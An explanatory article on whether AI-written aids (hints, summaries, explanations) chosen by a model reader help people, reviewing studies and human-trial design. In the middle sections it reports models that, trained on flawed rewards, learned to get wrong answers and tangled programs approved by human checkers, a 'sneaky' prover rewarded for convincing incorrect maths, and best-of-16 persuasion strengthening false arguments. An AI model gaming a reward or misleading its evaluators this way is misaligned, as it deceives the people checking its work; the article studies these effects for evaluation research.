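# How to test whether AI-written aids chosen by a model reader help people

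## What is an aid selected by a model reader, and why test it on people?

Language models write summaries of long documents, hints for homework problems and explanations of error messages. Each of these texts is an *aid*, something a person receives to help with a task. The model that writes it is the *generator*. A generator can produce dozens of aids for one task, and some will be better than others. Having people try them all is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to have a second language model, the *reader model*, attempt the task with each aid, and to keep the aids that help it most.

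Those aids may not be the ones that help people most, and finding out requires an experiment with human participants.

### How selection works

The generator writes n candidate aids for a task. The reader model attempts the task with each candidate in its prompt, usually several times because its output varies between runs. A program checks each attempt against a test suite or answer key. A candidate's *reader score* is the share of attempts with that candidate that succeed.

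*Selection* means keeping or rewarding aids by their reader score. In best-of-n selection, the system shows people only the top-scoring of n candidates. In training, the reader score serves as the reward for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator to produce high-scoring texts more often. Suppose a generator writes four hints for a bug and the reader model makes ten attempts with each, succeeding 3, 5, 8 and 4 times. Best-of-four selection keeps the third hint, while training would make the generator more likely to write similar hints. *Selection pressure* is how hard the system optimises for the score, so best of 100 applies more pressure than best of four.

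Teachers want a hint to do more than produce a correct next attempt. *Navigating the Landscape of Hint Generation Research* (Jangra, Mozafari and colleagues, 2024) describes hints as clues, prompts, questions or suggestions that help learners solve a problem while encouraging them to think for themselves. A reader score measures only whether the reader succeeds. A hint that gives the solution away, a problem called *answer leakage*, therefore raises the score without giving the learner any practice.

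### Programming hints in 2023

In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) built a clear early version with two now-obsolete OpenAI models. GPT-4 acted as the tutor and the weaker GPT-3.5 as a simulated student.

The input is an exercise and a student's Python program that fails at least one test. The system first runs the program to find a test case it fails. It also has GPT-4 write ten repairs, and keeps the working one that changes the student's code least. With this material in its prompt, GPT-4 writes a detailed explanation of the bug and a one-sentence hint. GPT-3.5 then tries to repair the program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. Call the numbers of working repairs n1 and n2. The system releases the hint only if

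n2 ≥ n1, and either n2 ≥ 5 or n2 ≥ n1 + 2.5.

The extra condition is there because almost any explanation satisfies n2 ≥ n1 when n1 is 0 or 1. If a hint fails the check, the whole process starts again, for at most three rounds. If every round fails, the student gets no automatic hint, and a human tutor can step in. The system applies a pass mark rather than ranking candidates, but the reader model's results still determine what the student sees.

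One student's palindrome checker reversed the original list in place, so the comparison always came out equal. GPT-3.5 repaired it twice without the explanation and six times with it, and the system accepted the hint. For another program, which merged two strings, GPT-4 failed to write a good hint in all three rounds, and the system rejected all three hints. In one of those rounds, GPT-3.5 repaired the program eight times without the explanation and zero times with it. GPT-3.5 was prompted to declare the explanation bad and stop if anything in it was incorrect or too confusing, so the zero may reflect either that judgment or ten failed repairs.

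The rule also lets through explanations that make no difference. If GPT-3.5 repairs a program seven times out of ten with or without the explanation (invented numbers), the hint passes. The check is better suited to catching wrong explanations than to finding the most helpful ones.

Phung and colleagues report *precision*, the percentage of released hints that experts rated good, and *coverage*, the percentage of buggy programs for which the system released a hint.

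| Exercises (buggy programs) | Precision without the GPT-3.5 check | Precision with it | Precision of human tutors | Coverage with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithms (25) | 82.0 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 76.0 |
| Regular expressions (24) | 91.7 | 97.6 | 91.7 | 87.5 |
| Data analysis (30) | 93.3 | 95.5 | 91.7 | 73.3 |

The samples are small. On the algorithm exercises, 94.7% is 18 good hints out of 19. On data analysis, the check added about two points across 22 released hints, a difference of less than one hint.

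A bigger limitation is that precision is based on the opinions of two experts, who also wrote the human tutors' hints, though neither rated their own. They judged whether each hint was correct, informative, easy to understand and not too revealing. Phung and colleagues acknowledge that no students took part.

GPT-3.5 was also given the explanation, whereas the student would get the hint. In the palindrome case, the explanation gives the fix, which is to pass a copy to the reversing function. The hint only tells the student to think about how Python passes mutable objects such as lists. Six repairs out of ten are good evidence that the explanation was sound, but they tell us very little about how far a beginner would get with the hint. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the hint instead, precision on the algorithm exercises fell to 89.3% and coverage to 56.0%.

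### Summaries in 2026

Researchers now use the same idea to train summarisers. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to read a scientific paper in chunks of about 500 tokens (word pieces) and rewrite a running summary of at most 500 tokens after each chunk. A separate model, which the training leaves unchanged, then answers five multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and choosing "insufficient information" scores 0.

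The reward for this final task arrives only after the last chunk, so it gives the summariser little guidance about which early details to keep. The researchers therefore add two rewards after every chunk, one for text that makes the answers easier to predict and one for text that the previous summary and the new chunk support. They phase both out midway through training. On 338 test papers, the full method scored 66.4%, compared with 31.3% for a summariser that was only prompted and 54.4% for one trained on the final task alone.

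The summaries serve as working memory for an AI agent, so it makes sense to test them on a model. Jeong and colleagues ran no human study, though they write that live user studies would complement their benchmarks. If a developer showed the same summaries to people, the 66.4% would be weak evidence of how much those people learned.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a related method that rewards a summariser when a solver model continues from the summary much as it would from the full reasoning. Fixed programs compute all four measures of summary quality, again with no human judge.

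### What a human study estimates

The quantity to estimate is the average difference in people's performance between two aids, for a stated population, task and time limit. If Y(A) is a person's score on a task with aid A within the time limit, and Y(B) is the score the same person would get with aid B, this quantity is the average of Y(A) − Y(B) over the people and tasks in question. It may change in size or even sign if the people are professionals instead of beginners, or if they have twenty minutes instead of two.

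*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for stating such a result. The researcher names the population and task, the condition, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the human outcome, the comparison and the study period, and adds that anything beyond this scope needs more evidence. Here is a filled-in version with invented numbers:

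In a one-hour session, first-year programming students had ten minutes to repair each program. Hints that passed a reader model's check raised the share of programs they repaired by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11), compared with random hints from the same generator. Further evidence would be needed to show the same effect for other students or tasks.

The precision figures from 2023 cannot go into this template, because they contain no human outcome. (The invented comparison, selected against unselected aids, gives the *selection effect*, one of several differences a study might measure.)

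A person can repair a given program for the first time only once, so no study observes both Y(A) and Y(B) for the same fresh attempt. Studies can instead compare groups formed by *random assignment*, in which chance decides who receives which aid. The groups then differ only by chance in skill, motivation and everything else, so a gap in results too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the aid caused it. If students chose their own hints, the more motivated ones might pick the longer hints and do better for reasons unrelated to the text. The *comparison group* receives the alternative, which may be another aid or none.

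A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that reflects how much chance could have affected it. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial with 238 physicians that compared two AI tools for drafting clinical notes, Nabla and DAX, with usual practice. Nabla cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5%, with an interval from a 17.2% cut to a 1.8% cut, all of which is on the side of saving time. DAX cut it by an estimated 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase. Because that interval includes zero, the trial doesn't establish whether DAX saves a modest amount of time or adds a little, but it doesn't show that DAX has no effect either.

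The physicians' trial had a *between-subject* design, in which each participant belongs to one group. In a *within-subject* design, each participant works under several conditions, with different tasks in each, and the researchers compare each person's results across conditions. This removes much of the noise from differences in skill, but it risks *carryover*, where someone who learns a trick from one aid may still use it with the next.

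Participants can misjudge which aid helped them, so a test has to measure each aid's effect. Lobentanzer also reviews a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks with AI tools from early 2025. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%.

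### Why a reader score might mislead

There is a decent case for trusting a model reader's scores. If an aid omits a necessary fact, neither a person nor a model can get it from the aid, and a wrong explanation can mislead both. The string-merging case is one example where these scores succeeded.

But an aid can earn a high training reward without being useful, even when every party is a model. In a dialogue experiment, Jeong and colleagues trained a summariser to track a simulated user's goals and mood, and rewarded it only for the accuracy of its last summary. Its accuracy score was 8.79 out of 10, close to the full method's 9.00. Yet an assistant using its summaries got satisfaction ratings 0.30 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than an assistant with no summary. They attribute this to errors in earlier summaries, which misled the assistant during the dialogue but were not penalised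 because only the last summary was scored. A model gave the satisfaction ratings, so the result is not evidence about people, but it is a reason to be suspicious of the training reward as a measure of usefulness.

With human readers there are at least three more specific worries. All are hypotheses, and a study could refute any of them.

The reader model may know more than the people it stands in for. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the competence paradox, because a capable model told to act as a novice cannot "unknow" what it has learned. Phung and colleagues had this problem when they used GPT-4 as the simulated student. It tended to repair programs even when the explanation was wrong, and precision on the algorithm exercises dropped to 84.8%. Using GPT-3.5, a weaker reader, helped, but it still repaired the string-merging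 program, which its human author had got wrong, eight times out of ten unaided. In the MaxIM experiments, removing the "insufficient information" option raised scores to between 88% and 94% for every method and summary length, because the model could rule out wrong options from prior knowledge. If the reader model does know more than the people it represents, selection will favour aids that skip steps a model can fill in, and those aids will lose some or all of their advantage among beginners.

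A model reader also processes the whole aid on every attempt, while a person with two minutes may skim, lose the thread or give up. MaxIM's final summaries held 54 claims that the source paper supported, against 33 for the prompt-only summariser, in almost the same number of tokens, or roughly nine tokens per claim instead of fifteen. If people struggle to take in so much, dense, high-scoring aids should help them more under a generous time limit than a tight one, which is easy to check by varying the limit.

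Finally, some wording may affect the reader model but not people, or people but not the model. Jeong and colleagues report that a summariser trained on the chunk-by-chunk rewards alone eventually drifted into "telegraphic strings". Jangra and colleagues list simple language, an encouraging tone and links to what the learner already knows among the marks of a good hint. An encouraging sentence might keep a frustrated student working without changing the reader score. One test is to rewrite selected aids in plain prose with the same content, then give both versions to the model and to people. If the rewrite lowers the reader score but leaves human performance unchanged, some of that score came from phrasing that did not help people.

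## Do aids that help a model reader also help people?

Aids that help a model reader often help people too, but not reliably. At least seven studies since 2019 have scored texts or explanations with a model and then tested them on people, and in most of these studies people did better with the higher-scoring material. In one, however, training a model to raise an automatic score made people much worse at noticing wrong answers. In another, people given explanations tuned to a model's decisions were only slightly more accurate than chance, and they did clearly better with explanations tuned to human decisions.

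None of the seven studies makes exactly the comparison of interest, between selected and unselected aids from the same generator. Several also used models that are long out of date. But the studies differ in what the score rewarded and how much the reader model already knew, and both differences seem to matter.

### Ranking explanations by whether a model succeeds

The mildest form of selection ranks the aids without changing them. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) did this for explanations of machine-learning predictions. These explanations are mostly numbers rather than prose. LIME and SHAP, for example, give each input to a prediction, such as a person's age, an importance score. A user study can practically compare only a few such methods, so the researchers wanted an easy way to choose them.

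SimEvals trains a separate agent, a small machine-learning model, for each explanation method. The agent gets the same information as a human participant and learns from labelled examples to answer the same questions. Its accuracy on new examples is the method's score.

The researchers tried this on three tasks:

- *Forward simulation:* predict the output of the model that the explanation describes.
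- *Counterfactual reasoning:* decide whether the output would rise if one particular input increased.
- *Data errors:* decide whether the model's training data contained a systematic error, in this case ages overwritten with the average age.

For forward simulation, they took the human results from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two tasks, they recruited 80 people per task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online piecework, and randomly assigned 20 to each condition. Each person answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

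| Task | Explanation | Agent accuracy (%) | Human accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100 | 81.9 ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 ± 8.5 |
| | None | 88.7 | 70.7 ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 ± 7.2 |
| | None | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |
| Data errors | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
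| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
| | None (model's prediction only) | 67.3 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |

The agent figures come from the largest amount of data the researchers tried. The margins on the human figures for the last two tasks are 95% confidence intervals.

The agents identified the methods that helped people most, even though the best method changed with the task. For both agents and people, LIME was far ahead on counterfactual questions and well behind on data errors, so a researcher who used the most popular method for both tasks would have made the wrong choice for one of them.

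The agents' ranking is much less useful below the top condition. On counterfactual questions, the agents ranked SHAP second and no explanation last, while for people those two places were swapped. Neither ordering means much, because the differences among the three conditions below the top one were not statistically significant for people, and the agents' error margins overlapped. Chen and colleagues advise paying attention only to clear differences between agents, and they present the method as a way to choose what to test in a human study, not as a replacement for one.

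The agents' scores were also far too high to predict human accuracy. With LIME, the agent answered 99.7% of counterfactual questions correctly, while people answered 69.4% correctly. Human scores varied more with LIME than with the other explanations. The researchers think this is because many participants worked out how to use LIME and others never did, a difference that an average over 20 people can hide.

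*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Zhou, Besch and colleagues, is the 2026 work closest to the case of interest. It uses plain English and a language model. The researchers asked 50 people to write directions to a hidden treasure on each of 24 grid maps, which produced 1,200 messages. The writers could see the whole map but knew that their partner would see only the squares nearby.

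The reader in this study has two parts. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, translates a message into program-like guidance, which sets out the moves to prefer and the places worth heading for. A planning program then searches for the treasure with that guidance, seeing only its surroundings, just as a person would. If the guidance is unusable or keeps leading to dead ends, the program asks the language model for another translation. The score of a message is

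U = −α × (average number of translations needed) − β × (length of the shortest successful path) + γ × (share of attempts that reach the treasure),

where α, β and γ are weights of zero or more. If no attempt succeeds, the maximum allowed number of steps stands in for the path length.

For each map, the researchers chose a high-scoring, a medium-scoring and a low-scoring message. After registering their predictions, they had 50 new participants search without any message and another 150 search with one message per map, drawn equally from the three levels. Having a message shortened people's paths by 7.73 steps on average (95% interval 6.12 to 9.05). Among people with a message, each increase in score level, from low to medium or medium to high, shortened the path by 3.65 steps (3.00 to 4.25). For scale, paths averaged about 25 steps when the message contained directions for moving and about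 34 when it did not.

This is the best evidence so far that a reader score based on a language model can pick out texts that help people do something. The effect is not small, and it was measured in what people did rather than what they thought of the message. A working system would probably help people less, for two reasons. First, a user would gain only the difference between a selected message and a random one, which is smaller than the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring messages. Second, people wrote all of these messages for other people, so selection could find an unusually clear message but not one in a style that only a machine could follow.

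Even so, the model's results and people's ratings differed for some messages. Zhou and colleagues compared how often the model reader succeeded with each message with how helpful another 50 people rated it. Nineteen messages did well only with the model and 15 only with people. The messages that did well only with people were about twice as long (35.1 words on average against 16.8), and 60% of them contained exact step counts, compared with 16% of those that did well only with the model. One miscounted step can put the planner off course for the rest of the route, whereas a person may well notice the mistake and correct for it. Because these are ratings, they don't prove that people would have found the treasure faster with the longer messages.

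Whether a model reader's score predicted what people found helpful also depended on the reader's design, even for the same messages. The researchers tried a simpler reader, in which the language model picked each move directly from the message and the surroundings, without first making a plan. They then predicted people's ratings from the full reader's score, the simpler reader's score and the message's length together. Going from the lowest to the highest full score on a map was associated with a rating about 38 points higher, compared with about 0.1 points for the same change in the simpler score.

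### Scores based on approval

In both of those studies the reader had to get something right. A system can also score a text by whether the reader accepts what it says. This method is tempting because nobody has to know the correct answer, but it has had the worst results.

In an early success, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, trained a system to pick the sentences in a passage that would most convince a question-answering model of a given answer. The same sentences made that answer more plausible to other models and to people, and people could answer questions correctly from about 20% of the passage. The system could only choose sentences from the passage, so it could not invent support for a wrong answer.

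Free-form arguments lack that protection. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models argued about questions on short stories that the judge could not read. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and then, prompted to predict a judge's preference, picked the most persuasive. This is best-of-16 selection that scores persuasiveness instead of correct answers.

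The researchers tried two main arrangements. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The researchers recruited 30 human judges, kept 21 after a test phase, and collected 953 judgements on a final set of 47 questions.

| Arrangement | Human judges correct (%) | Model judges correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88 | 76 |
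| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| No arguments | 60 | 48 |

People gained from arguments that a model had selected, and gained more from debate than from consultancy. But every argument in this comparison had been selected as the best of 16, so the comparison doesn't show how much the selection itself contributed.

The evidence on that comes mostly from model judges. Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive debaters and consultants were by changing the number of candidates and the underlying model. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did. The likely reason is that chat models start out fairly good at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones, so picking the most persuasive of 16 attempts improves false arguments more. A consultant's false argument goes unopposed, whereas in a debate an opponent can point out its flaws. People also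 judged less accurately when the debaters had lower ratings, which fits the debate result.

GPT-4-Turbo, the reader model, favoured longer arguments, even when they were lower in quality, so the researchers discarded any argument outside 70 to 150 words. Without that limit, best-of-16 selection would have partly selected for length. The researchers also gave the debaters a tool that marked quotations as verified if they matched the story. Model judges did worse without the quotations, because the side defending the wrong answer could lie more easily.

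In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of heavier optimisation without an opponent. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on a reward meant to reflect human judgements. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

The researchers tried two rewards for the questions. One came from a model trained to imitate the human judgements from the debate experiments, and the other from a model trained on users' general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, instead of using a learned reward. They chose this rule because the students in their pilot study mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests.

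They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The first group had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run code. The *false positive rate* in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | False positives before training (%) | False positives after training (%) |
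|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated judgements | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

After training, the model's outputs were hardly more correct, but people approved of them more often. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

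By ordinary standards, the two-test reward was a very good stand-in for a human evaluator. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness. So a developer who checked the reward against human judgements before training would have had no warning of what happened next.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models did improve at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

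These experiments differ from the use of hints and summaries because people were judging an output instead of using it to do their own work. A reader score that requires a right answer should be safer than one that requires approval. But if a program checks the reader's attempts with just two easy tests, a generator can learn to produce aids that only help the reader pass those tests.

### Training a generator against a smaller reader

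Training can also reward a model for producing both a correct answer and a text that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school maths and models from the GPT-4 family.

They first showed why correctness alone isn't enough. A model rewarded only for right answers became more accurate, but its written solutions got worse. It started solving each problem several ways in a row, and late in training the text was largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

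As a remedy, they add a much smaller reader model, the *verifier*, and train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then train the generator in two roles. The "helpful" role is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. After each round, they train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the new solutions, so its training data contains the kind of mistake that the previous verifier scored highly.

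The exact reward is worth a look. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. Then

- if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), the reward is V′;
- if V′ is above zero and the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −V′;
- if V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1.

Under the last rule, a correct solution that the verifier rates as less convincing than average earns −1. The generator therefore has to produce solutions that are correct and that this small model rates as convincing. Training worked less well with an alternative reward that put correctness first, and the researchers didn't test that version on people.

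In the main human study, 75 paid contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions, with up to 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model, the model trained only for correctness, and the helpful role after successive rounds.

As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's, but no easier. The generator had become substantially better at maths, though it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. So training against the verifier preserved readability that ordinary training would have lost.

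The verifier's size relative to the generator's seemed to matter. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the generator's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions filled up with empty, repetitive phrases. When the two were the same size, the generator was good at maths, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier stopped getting harder to fool.

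Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They did most of their tuning on the thousandth-size verifier and can't rule out that the other sizes would have worked with different settings. The human judgements for the equal-size case also come from a pilot that they describe as potentially flawed. These results don't establish that verifiers for today's models should be a thousandth of the generator's size.

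### A reader that already knows the answer

Shu, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) ran the most direct test of whether a model can stand in for people when training aids. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, they gave people short social-media posts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. The aid was a list of two to six tips beginning "Look for", with no verdict on who wrote the post.

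First, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about whether posts were written by humans or AI, with tips from three leading language models. They were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human-written posts and only 41.2% of the AI-written ones.

The researchers used these records to build a *human decision simulator*, a model that predicts what people will choose after reading an aid. The language model Qwen 3.6 processes the post and the tips, and five small neural networks turn its internal representation into the probability that a person will answer "AI". On new posts, the simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. Because people often disagree about the same post and tips, always predicting the majority's choice would have matched only 72.9% of the recorded decisions. A version given the post without the tips predicted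 60.8% correctly, so the simulator's predictions depend on the aid.

The simulator then supplies the reward for training the generator, a method the researchers call HD-RL. Let q be the simulator's probability that a person who sees this post with these tips decides correctly. The reward is

r = max(1 + ln q, −5).

If q is 1, the reward is 1. If q is 0.5 it is about 0.31, and if q is 0.1 it is about −1.30. Because the reward is logarithmic, it changes more when q is low. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. Training therefore puts most weight on avoiding tips that would mislead nearly everyone. The floor of −5, which applies when q is below about 0.0025, keeps a single extreme prediction from dominating. Two small penalties discourage long tips and large departures from the original model.

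For each post, the generator writes eight sets of tips. Training makes the sets with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Taking the logarithm of q doesn't change how the sets for a post rank, apart from ties at the floor. Shu and colleagues leave open whether using q itself as the reward would work as well.

The important comparison is with a second generator, which the researchers trained in the same way except that Qwen 3.6 instead of people made the 21,263 decisions. They also trained two generators without a simulator. They rewarded one when its own verdict on the post was right, and the other learned from the tips that a model judge preferred. They then randomly assigned 693 new participants to the four conditions and collected 7,455 decisions. The accuracies below are estimates adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

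| What the generator learned from | Participants | Overall accuracy (%) | Human-written posts (%) | AI-written posts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of human decisions | 230 | 63.7 | 66.6 | 60.7 |
| Simulator of model decisions | 136 | 55.1 | 61.8 | 48.2 |
| Its own verdicts | 119 | 54.6 | 61.0 | 48.1 |
| A model judge's preferences | 208 | 51.0 | 57.6 | 44.3 |

Using real human decisions instead of a model's added 8.6 percentage points. Most of the gain came from AI-written posts, where it was 12.5 points. On human-written posts it was 4.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.113).

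Shu and colleagues suggest the explanation is that Qwen could already recognise AI writing, so its decisions are weak evidence of which tips would help someone who can't. In the role of participant, Qwen was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. This problem is known as the competence paradox in research on simulated students.

The hypothesis is good, but details of the prompt complicate it. The model was prompted to decide whether an AI or a human wrote the text, but not to make the mistakes an ordinary person would make. The experiment therefore fairly tests a plain reader model, but not the best imitation of a person that prompting could produce.

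The model was also much more consistent than people. Predicting the most common answer for each post and set of tips would be right 95.3% of the time for the model and 72.9% for people. If the model gives almost the same answer whatever the tips are, the eight sets of tips for a post will get nearly the same reward. The training method rescales rewards within each group of eight, so it could amplify differences that are mostly noise. Hiding the tips from the simulator of model decisions and measuring how much its accuracy drops would help check this. If accuracy hardly changes, the reward contained little information about the tips.

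People seem to have taken the wording of the tips as a verdict on whether AI wrote the post, which may be why the successful tips worked. On AI-written posts in the original data, people were right 65.3% of the time when the tips used words associated with AI writing, such as "balanced" or "polished", and 37.3% of the time when the tips pointed to human-sounding features. After HD-RL training, the tips for one AI-written post mention "carefully balanced disclaimers" and those for one human-written post mention "grammatical awkwardness".

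The generator doesn't see the right answer, but it can often work it out. The one trained on its own verdicts reached 85.7% accuracy on test posts. Some of the human improvement could therefore come from tips that pass on the generator's guess through their choice of words, which is a mild form of answer leakage. (The trial also had no unaided group and no group with tips from the untrained generator, so 63.7% can't be turned into a gain over either.)

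*KnowledgeGain* (2026), which uses a simulated reader to estimate how much people learn from science news, also found that a model can be too capable to stand in for human readers. With a plain prompt, the model was far too accurate and never indicated that it didn't know an answer. The two changes that helped most were an "I don't know" option and a sampling method that prompts the model to express its uncertainty in words. Together they brought its overall accuracy close to that of people. The simulated reader still had more prior knowledge than people, and it chose "I don't know" too often after reading a tweet. It also matched people less closely on individual questions than on the totals, so *KnowledgeGain* recommends using the simulator to compare texts, but not to replace human evaluation.

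Upgrading the reader model may not make its scores a better guide to people. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at predicting how people read. They attribute this to the models' huge training data and to their superior memory, both for that data and for the text in front of them. The paper studies reading behaviour, not the usefulness of aids, so it is only indirect evidence here.

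### Which conditions go with success

Looking across the studies, selection seems to help people when three things hold.

The score should depend on a right answer. The best evidence for this is the control by Wen and colleagues, which kept the training method and the tasks the same but changed the reward from a proxy to true correctness. The debate results suggest that persuasion can also work as a score if someone argues the other side, at least when both sides can quote a source the judge trusts.

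The reader should also need the aid. In the treasure hunt, the planner could see no more of the map than a person could, and the judges in the debates had not read the story. The model that classified posts in Shu and colleagues' experiment needed the tips much less. But a reader can be stronger than the people it stands in for. In forward simulation, agents without explanations scored 18 points higher than people without explanations, yet the agents still ranked the explanations correctly. Their score of 88.7% without explanations left room to improve, and their results differed visibly depending on which explanation they received.

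Finally, something should stop the texts from drifting towards whatever scores well. Two of the successful studies avoided this because the researchers only ranked existing explanations. Kirchner and colleagues kept retraining their verifier on wrong solutions that had fooled earlier versions. The rewards that led to misleading answers and programs stayed fixed throughout training. But this is the weakest of the three patterns, because the simulator of human decisions also stayed fixed and people still benefited from it.

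The seven studies can't establish the three conditions because they differ in task, participants, time limits and models all at once, so almost any feature that the successful ones share could explain their success. Contrasts within a single study are more trustworthy evidence, but only a few have human results. The comparison of human and model decisions is the only randomised one that bears directly on whether the model reader already knows too much, and it covers one task, one model and one prompt. Finding the point where a useful score turns harmful would require holding the model reader fixed, increasing the selection pressure step by step and testing people at each level, which none of the seven studies did. The published record may also be too favourable, since a screening method that failed to predict anything about people is harder to publish.

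The evidence is also limited by the tasks studied, in which participants found treasure, checked other people's or models' work, and sorted posts into two piles. Nobody repaired their own program with a selected hint or worked from a selected summary of a long report. For those uses, the evidence supports at best a guess, which depends heavily on the reader model. If a reader model repairs nine programs in ten without a hint (an invented figure), its results reveal very little about which hint is better. A developer can check for this in an afternoon by running the model without the hints.

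## What should participants do, and how should it be scored?

Participants should do the job that the aid is for, and their score should be how often they get it right. If the aid is a hint about a bug, they should repair the program and be scored on whether the repair passes a full set of tests. If it is a summary of a court ruling, they should answer questions about the ruling. If the aid is supposed to teach something, they should also solve new problems without it. Asking participants whether the aid was helpful is much easier, but it is a poor substitute for scoring their work.

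### Choosing the items

Graders should be able to mark the answers without knowing which aid each participant had. Program repairs suit this well because every repair is run against the same tests.

The items also need to leave room for improvement. If people already get 95% right unaided, a perfect aid can add only five points, and any two decent aids will look alike. Pardos and Bhandari (2023) had this problem in *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints*, where one group scored 80% before seeing any hints and 82% afterwards. Items that nearly everyone fails are no better. A small pilot without aids will show whether the items are too easy or too hard. As a rule of thumb, an unaided score between 30% and 70% is about right, provided people couldn't reach it by guessing.

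The items must also not be ones that were used to choose the aids, a mistake that is easy to make with summaries. Suppose (all numbers invented) that a report contains 20 important facts, each candidate summary has room for 10, and the reader score depends on five questions, each about a different fact. With enough candidates, the winning summary will contain all five of those facts. If participants then answer the same five questions, they will score 100% with the selected summary and about 50% with a random one. But the selected summary still contains only 10 of the 20 facts, so participants would do no better with it than with a random summary on new questions drawn from the whole report.

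The rule needs some interpretation for hints. In real use, the system picks a hint for a bug by having the reader model try to fix that bug, so participants should try to fix it too. But the exercises should be new to the generator, and so should at least some of the tests used to judge whether a repair works.

### Questions about a summary

The question writer should work from the source document and finish the questions before seeing any of the summaries. Questions written from a summary don't test for what it leaves out. For example, a hospital discharge summary that omitted the patient's new medication would lose no marks, because no question would cover it.

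Question wording also matters. In *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, 99 people each read three of four discharge summaries. After each one, they answered eight factual questions and two about how well they felt they had understood it. The factual questions sensibly cover what every patient needs to know, including their diagnosis, medications and treatment. But one of them is "Do you know your diagnosis?" A person can answer yes to that and be wrong, so "What is your diagnosis?" would be safer.

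The design of *Translating Legalese* (2023) would also work for comparing selected and unselected summaries. Its 120 participants each read summaries of five US Supreme Court decisions. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned participants either a simple summary by GPT-4 or one by legal professionals, and compared how many comprehension questions they answered correctly. The researchers asked separately about the summaries' quality and usefulness.

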